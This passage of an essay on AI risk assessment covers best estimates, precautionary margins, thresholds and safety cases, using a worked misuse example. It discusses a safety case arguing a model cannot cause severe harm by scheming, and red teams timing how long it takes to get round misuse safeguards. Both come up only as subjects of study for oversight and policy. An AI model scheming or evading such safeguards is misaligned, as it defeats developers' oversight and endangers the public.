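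Not restricting AI is also a decision, and it is sensible only if the risk is low enough. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made this point by asking how they could be confident that restrictions would probably increase the danger if nobody can forecast it. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, which rules out anything resembling insurance. A precaution that costs $1 and prevents a loss of $1,000 is well worth taking at a risk of 0.3%, but not at zero.

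Unreliable estimates can still settle some questions. If a safeguard is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.1%, the institute's experts and Hubinger should both support it despite their disagreement. But if a long halt to AI development is worthwhile only when the risk is above 5%, the decision depends on whether 2% or 10% is closer to the truth, and neither estimate is reliable enough to settle that alone. A government considering a halt should ask Hubinger and the experts for their reasons and give more weight to the ones it can check.

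### Does the lack of a record favour a margin?

An assessor who writes 3% to be safe, because a 1% estimate can't be verified, still has an estimate that can't be verified. Showing that 3% is too high would take the same 147 assessments without the harm occurring. The lack of a track record gives no reason to multiply the estimate by three rather than thirty, or to multiply it at all. If the assessor has particular reasons to think that 1% is too low, the best estimate should reflect them.

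The known errors also go in both directions. Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, then overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Companies gain from low estimates of their own models' dangers, while people who chose a career in AI safety may tend toward high ones. Applying the same multiplier to every estimate would correct some errors and make others worse.

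The lack of a record makes it more dangerous to wait and see whether an estimate is right. A company whose estimate is far too high wastes money on safeguards and may never learn that it did, but one whose estimate is far too low may find out through a catastrophe. That is a good reason to act at a lower probability and build safeguards early, without changing the estimate.

Margins are also easier to justify on quantities that someone can measure. Suppose AI has passed certain tests two years earlier, on average, than a panel forecast. A developer can correct for that by expecting the next ability two years sooner than the panel forecasts, and can add a margin by having its safeguards ready a year before that. When the ability arrives, the developer will learn whether preparing three years ahead of the panel's date was enough and can adjust the margin for the next one.

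## How can one assessment give both a best estimate and a margin?

An assessor can report the probability they believe and how unsure they are of it, and decision-makers can then add a margin separately. The opening example, with its best estimate of 2%, shows how this could work.

### A worked assessment

The assessor first has to define the event. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developer doesn't share). According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company's paper never defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

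Suppose the assessor in the opening example chooses to assess the risk of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people, happens within 12 months of release and would not have happened without the model. Three things have to go wrong for such an attack to happen, and the assessor is unsure how likely each one is.

| Step | Possible values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a serious attempt to use the model for such an attack | 20%, 40% or 60%, equally likely | 40% |
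| They get round the safeguards | 25%, 50% or 75%, equally likely | 50% |
| The model's help makes the attack succeed when it would have failed | 5% if the tests were about right (8 chances in 9), 50% if they badly understated the model (1 in 9) | 10% |

If the three uncertainties are independent, the averages multiply to give the best estimate:

40% × 50% × 10% = 2%

To find the range, the assessor calculates the risk for all 18 combinations of values. The worst is 60% × 75% × 50%, or 22.5%, and it has a 1 in 81 chance of being the right one. Only four combinations give a risk above 7.5%, and together they have a 4 in 81 chance, just under 5%, so the 95th percentile is 7.5%. Taking the highest value at every step would have tripled that figure, because of the same compounding that affected the chemical estimates.

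The assessor can also find out which step matters most by fixing one at a time. Moving either the first or second step from its lowest value to its highest raises the risk from 1% to 3%. Doing the same with the third raises it from 1% to 10%, so the accuracy of the tests matters by far the most. The best estimate also assumes that the steps are independent. If a model whose capabilities the tests had understated could also help attackers get round the safeguards, the second step would be 75% in that case, and the best estimate would rise to about 2.6%.

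The assessor's summary could read:

> We put the chance of such an attack at about 2%. We think there is a 1 in 20 chance that our estimate would be above 7.5% if we could settle our main uncertainties. The biggest uncertainty is whether our tests understated the model's capabilities. We put the risk at about 1% if they didn't and 10% if they did. We have not raised any of these figures as a precaution.

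### Applying a threshold and a margin

The executives' threshold for a two-month delay was 5%. Suppose they also have the less disruptive option of releasing the model now with stricter filters that sometimes block legitimate users. The filters have a smaller downside relative to the harm they prevent, so the threshold for using them is 2.5%.

Koessler and colleagues describe similar pairs of thresholds in other industries. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, companies in many industries must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

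The executives then add a margin by deciding to act at half of each threshold. They record that they chose this margin because the company uses the same tests for all its models, so one mistake could lead to several disasters.

| Best estimate | Decision without the margin | Decision with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25% | Release | Release |
| 1.25% to 2.5% | Release | Release with stricter filters |
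| 2.5% to 5% | Release with stricter filters | Delay |
| Above 5% | Delay | Delay |

At 2%, the margin leads the company to add the filters. A conservative estimate of 10% would have led to a delay instead.

The 95th percentile doesn't appear in the table, but the executives can use it to see that more testing could be worthwhile. Finding out whether the tests had underestimated the model would change the decision here, to a delay if they had and to a release without the filters if they hadn't.

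### Recording cautious assumptions

Assessors sometimes have to use a cautious value because they have no time or data to find a better one. They can still let readers remove the caution by recording each assumption, which way it moves the result and by roughly how much. Suppose a colleague assesses the same model and reports 3.6%, with this record:

| Assumption | Colleague's best guess | Direction | Effect on the result |
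|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers get round the safeguards 75% of the time | 50% | Raises the risk | × 1.5 |
| Every attacker has specialist equipment | Three in four do | Raises the risk | × 1.33 |
| Only organised groups attempt attacks | Lone attackers account for a tenth of the risk | Lowers the risk | × 0.9 |

The three effects multiply to 1.8, and 3.6% divided by 1.8 is 2%, so the two assessors agree. A reader who thinks the 75% is realistic can keep it and remove the other two, which gives 3%. Dividing like this works only when an assumption multiplies the whole result. Otherwise, the assessor should rerun the calculation without the assumption and publish both results.

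The record should include assumptions that make the risk look smaller, which a developer has less reason to publicize. Google DeepMind's safety case assumed that an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The outside reviewers objected that a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 without any stealth. They could challenge the assumption because Google DeepMind had published it.

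*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and defend a list of the assumptions behind their tests, with outside experts reviewing it. Examples include the assumptions that the developer has thought of every way a model could cause harm, and that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones. Barnett and Thiergart would stop development if the developer couldn't justify these assumptions, and they believe many can't currently be justified well. A company could adopt the list without accepting that rule. If the list also gave the direction and size of the error each assumption could cause in the risk estimate, it would show which of the weak assumptions could change the decision.

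Some assumptions are simplifications known to be false. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, ask assessors to search for these and explain why each is "true enough" for the decision. The worked assessment treats the tests as either about right or badly wrong, with nothing in between. This simplification is good enough for choosing between filters and a delay, but it would be too crude for setting an insurance premium.

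### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Developers can measure the second step of the worked assessment, getting round the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an imaginary developer could turn such measurements into a yearly risk. The developer pays a red team, people who try to defeat the safeguards, to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It records how long each person takes to get each answer. If the safeguards would have led to a ban, the developer adds the time needed to open a new account.

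The developer then works out how many attackers would give up. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and could get them in 20 days from a model without safeguards. The red team's results suggest that getting round the safeguards would add 40 days. The novice therefore has the same chance of success after 60 days as they would have had after 20. The rest of the calculation is

expected yearly harm = attempts × average chance of success × harm per success

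Suppose ten novices attempt an attack each year. Without safeguards, getting all the answers they need from the model takes 20 days, and six of them would persist that long. With safeguards it takes 60 days, and only one would persist. Those who get all the answers have a 10% chance of success, and the rest fail. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.6 a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them. If 0.04 would succeed without any AI, the model with safeguards adds 0.06. At 1,000 deaths per attack, that is 60 expected deaths a year, which the developer compares with a risk threshold of, say, 100 deaths a year.

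Clymer and colleagues build in caution at nearly every stage. The red team should be more skilled than the average novice, with at least the same resources and generous pay for success. Experts choose cautious values for the number of attempts and the other inputs. Clymer and colleagues also assume, for instance, that attempts are independent and that the model affects the risk only by changing how long an attack takes. They admit that some of these assumptions are false, but say that all of them "can be made conservative".

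The developer keeps testing after release and allows itself a month to fix a weakness. To check that a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone found a method that defeated all the safeguards at once. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers need time to finish their work, so the developer would have about two months to spare. An attack that needs only a few answers would leave much less time, and the researchers say their method doesn't yet cover that case.

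One of the choices that Clymer and colleagues call conservative seems not to be. In the tests, the developer fixes each weakness after three successful requests or 24 hours, but in the released product only every 24 hours. Faster repairs should make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues rely on an expert judgement that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day, but even if that is right, the choice seems neutral rather than cautious. Recording whether each assumption raises or lowers the estimated risk would help reviewers notice this.

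The developer could also run the calculation twice. If two novices would persist for 60 days instead of one, the expected number of deaths rises from 60 to 160, which is above the threshold of 100. Reporting both figures, rather than only 160, would show that the result depends on a cautious guess about patience and that the developer should study how long attackers persist. Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution risks "crying wolf", and they describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

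### When the argument might be wrong

Engineers dealt with doubtful arguments about software long before AI developers did. In the early 1990s, Britain was licensing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which relied on software to protect it in an emergency. The original requirement was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. The regulators accepted a limit of one in 1,000, partly because a simpler backup system could compensate for the looser limit.

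At one stage, people seemed to reason that they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, so they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out when such reasoning is valid. Suppose an expert has a doubt of x that the chance of failure is at most y, and can say nothing more. In the worst case, the chance of failure is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The overall chance of failure is then at most

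(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

With 99% confidence that the chance of failure is at most 0.1%, x is 0.01 and y is 0.001, so the bound is

0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.01099, or 1.099%

Almost all of this bound comes from the expert's 1% doubt. Making the software perfect if the expert is right would lower the bound only to 1%, while halving the doubt would lower it to about 0.6%. To justify the reasoning at Sizewell, an expert would have had to be 99.91% confident in the figure of 1 in 10,000.

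In an earlier paper, *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) suggest a milder version, in which an expert might be sure of not being wrong by more than a factor of 100, though they think this would be harder to defend. The chance of failure would then be at most 10% if the expert was wrong, and the bound would fall from 1.099% to 0.199%. They also asked 12 safety experts to judge a real safety function. Three had serious doubts about it. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail no more than once in 100 demands, yet their average estimate was right at that limit because of the small chance that the function was much worse.

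The full bound is too pessimistic when the assessor has some idea of what would happen if the argument failed. In the worked assessment, the assessor is 8/9 sure that the tests are about right, in which case the average risk is 1%. The assessor believes the risk is 10% if they aren't, which makes the best estimate 2%. Treating an attack as certain in that second case would give a bound of 12%, six times the best estimate, but the assessor has no reason to discard the 10% figure.

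Bishop and colleagues also consider their bound too conservative to be useful before any testing. Successful use soon lowers it, because a system that always fails would fail the first time. With 99% confidence that the chance of failure is at most 0.05%, the bound starts at 1.05%. It falls to 0.085% after 10 demands without a failure and to 0.057% after 50. The tests have to resemble real use, though, and someone has to notice every failure. A developer might manage this for a filter that handles millions of requests, but when estimating the yearly chance of a catastrophe, a year without one would count as a single success.

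The bound also applies only to the next demand. The worst-case chance of at least one failure in 100 demands is about 10%. Treating 1.099% as an ordinary failure rate would give 67%, because it ignores that the expert is either right or wrong about all 100. An assessor who wants a cautious figure for a year therefore has to calculate it for the whole year, rather than scale up a cautious daily figure.

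### Confidence in a whole safety case

An AI safety case has many parts, and small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the whole. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment's claim was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-assisted attack and take its model offline within seven days. Detecting the attack would take one day, updating the safety case five days and shutting off the model another day. The fragment had seven parts, counting the evidence and supporting assumptions. To be 95% confident in the whole claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

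They calculated the overall confidence in two ways. One multiplies together the confidences in the parts, which is right if the parts are independent. The other adds up the doubts about the parts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a lower limit even if the parts aren't independent. With invented confidences of 60% to 90% in the parts, the first method gave about 17% and the second gave zero.

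A confidence of 17% in this argument doesn't mean an 83% chance of disaster, because the developer might, for example, take eight days to respond and still prevent any harm. A more thorough case can also score lower because it lists more of its assumptions. Barrett and colleagues therefore found the process more useful for locating weak points than for producing a final number. They recommend asking outsiders to look for flaws, and showing executives the results visually where possible.

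A statement of confidence also has to include what the risk would be if the argument is wrong. For example, a developer might be 95% confident that a model's yearly risk is about 0.5%. The best estimate is then about 0.6% if the risk would otherwise be 2%, but about 3% if it would otherwise be 50%.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The executives in the worked example compare an estimated risk directly with a threshold. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues advised AI companies not to rely mainly on such comparisons yet, because estimates of AI risk were so unreliable. They recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those. Companies could use risk thresholds more directly if the estimates improved.

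The worked assessment shows how to convert a risk limit into a capability threshold. The first two steps have average probabilities of 40% and 50%, so the risk is 20% of the probability of the third step, that the model's help makes the difference. The executives want to delay a model if its risk reaches 2.5%, which corresponds to 12.5% on the third step. They can make 12.5% their capability threshold and look for a test that shows when a model has reached it. If better safeguards later reduced the second step to 10%, the same risk would correspond to 62.5% on the third step. A company that kept the old threshold would then delay models that its own risk limit allowed.

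Even with this conversion, the company needs the unreliable estimates to set the capability threshold. But it can make them before it knows how a particular model performed, and a test result is harder to dispute than a probability.

Practice has changed only partly since 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still use capability thresholds, though OpenAI says it now also estimates the probability of some harms. The 2026 review of Google DeepMind's scheming case found no published targets for how far the company should reduce the risk.

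Clymer and colleagues compare expected harm directly with a risk threshold. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a reusable pattern for accepting risks below a threshold, but they note that acceptable levels are hard to define when nobody has yet observed the harm. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety engineers normally set an acceptable level of risk as part of the work that supports a safety case. Without that work, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used only to approve a decision without scrutiny.

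The 2024 advice still seems right for most decisions about catastrophic risks, because the estimates remain hard to check. But companies should publish the risk threshold behind each capability threshold so that outsiders can check the conversion.

### Objections and remedies

Critics can fairly say that the worked assessment makes guesses look like measurements. The "one in nine" is a judgement, and an equally careful assessor might have said one in six. Rounding the results helps, but the assessor can do more by showing how wrong the guess would have to be to change the decision. If q is the chance that the tests badly understated the model, the best estimate is

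1% + 9% × q

The company adds filters if this is between 1.25% and 2.5%, which means q is between 1 in 36 and 1 in 6. Readers don't have to accept "one in nine" exactly, only decide whether the true figure is likely to be in that range. Anyone who thinks it is one in five can see that they should favour a delay.

People may also quote whichever number suits them. A campaigner might report a 7.5% risk of mass murder, while the company's press office reports 1% because that is the most likely case. The assessor can make this harder by putting the best estimate first and explaining the upper figure in the next sentence, as in the sample summary. Executives are easier to help than the public because the assessor can check what they have understood. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that decision makers show they can explain a safety argument, reason with it, predict what would follow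 from a change, challenge it and revise it, and that they list what they don't understand. For example, the assessor could ask what the company should do if it learned that attackers get round the safeguards 75% of the time. An executive who had understood the assessment would answer that the risk would rise to 3% and the company should delay. The researchers have designed tests of this kind but haven't yet tried them on real decision makers.

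A company could also choose its threshold after seeing the result. If the best estimate is 2% and the filters would annoy a large customer, executives may choose a smaller margin to avoid using them. Koessler and colleagues favour setting thresholds in advance partly to prevent this. The company should give a dated copy of its thresholds and margin to an outside reviewer before testing begins. It may still have good reasons to change them later, for instance if the filters block far more legitimate users than expected. In that case it should publish the decision under both the old rule and the new one. Since fixed thresholds give executives more reason to try to influence the estimate, the reviewer should also see the test results before they do.
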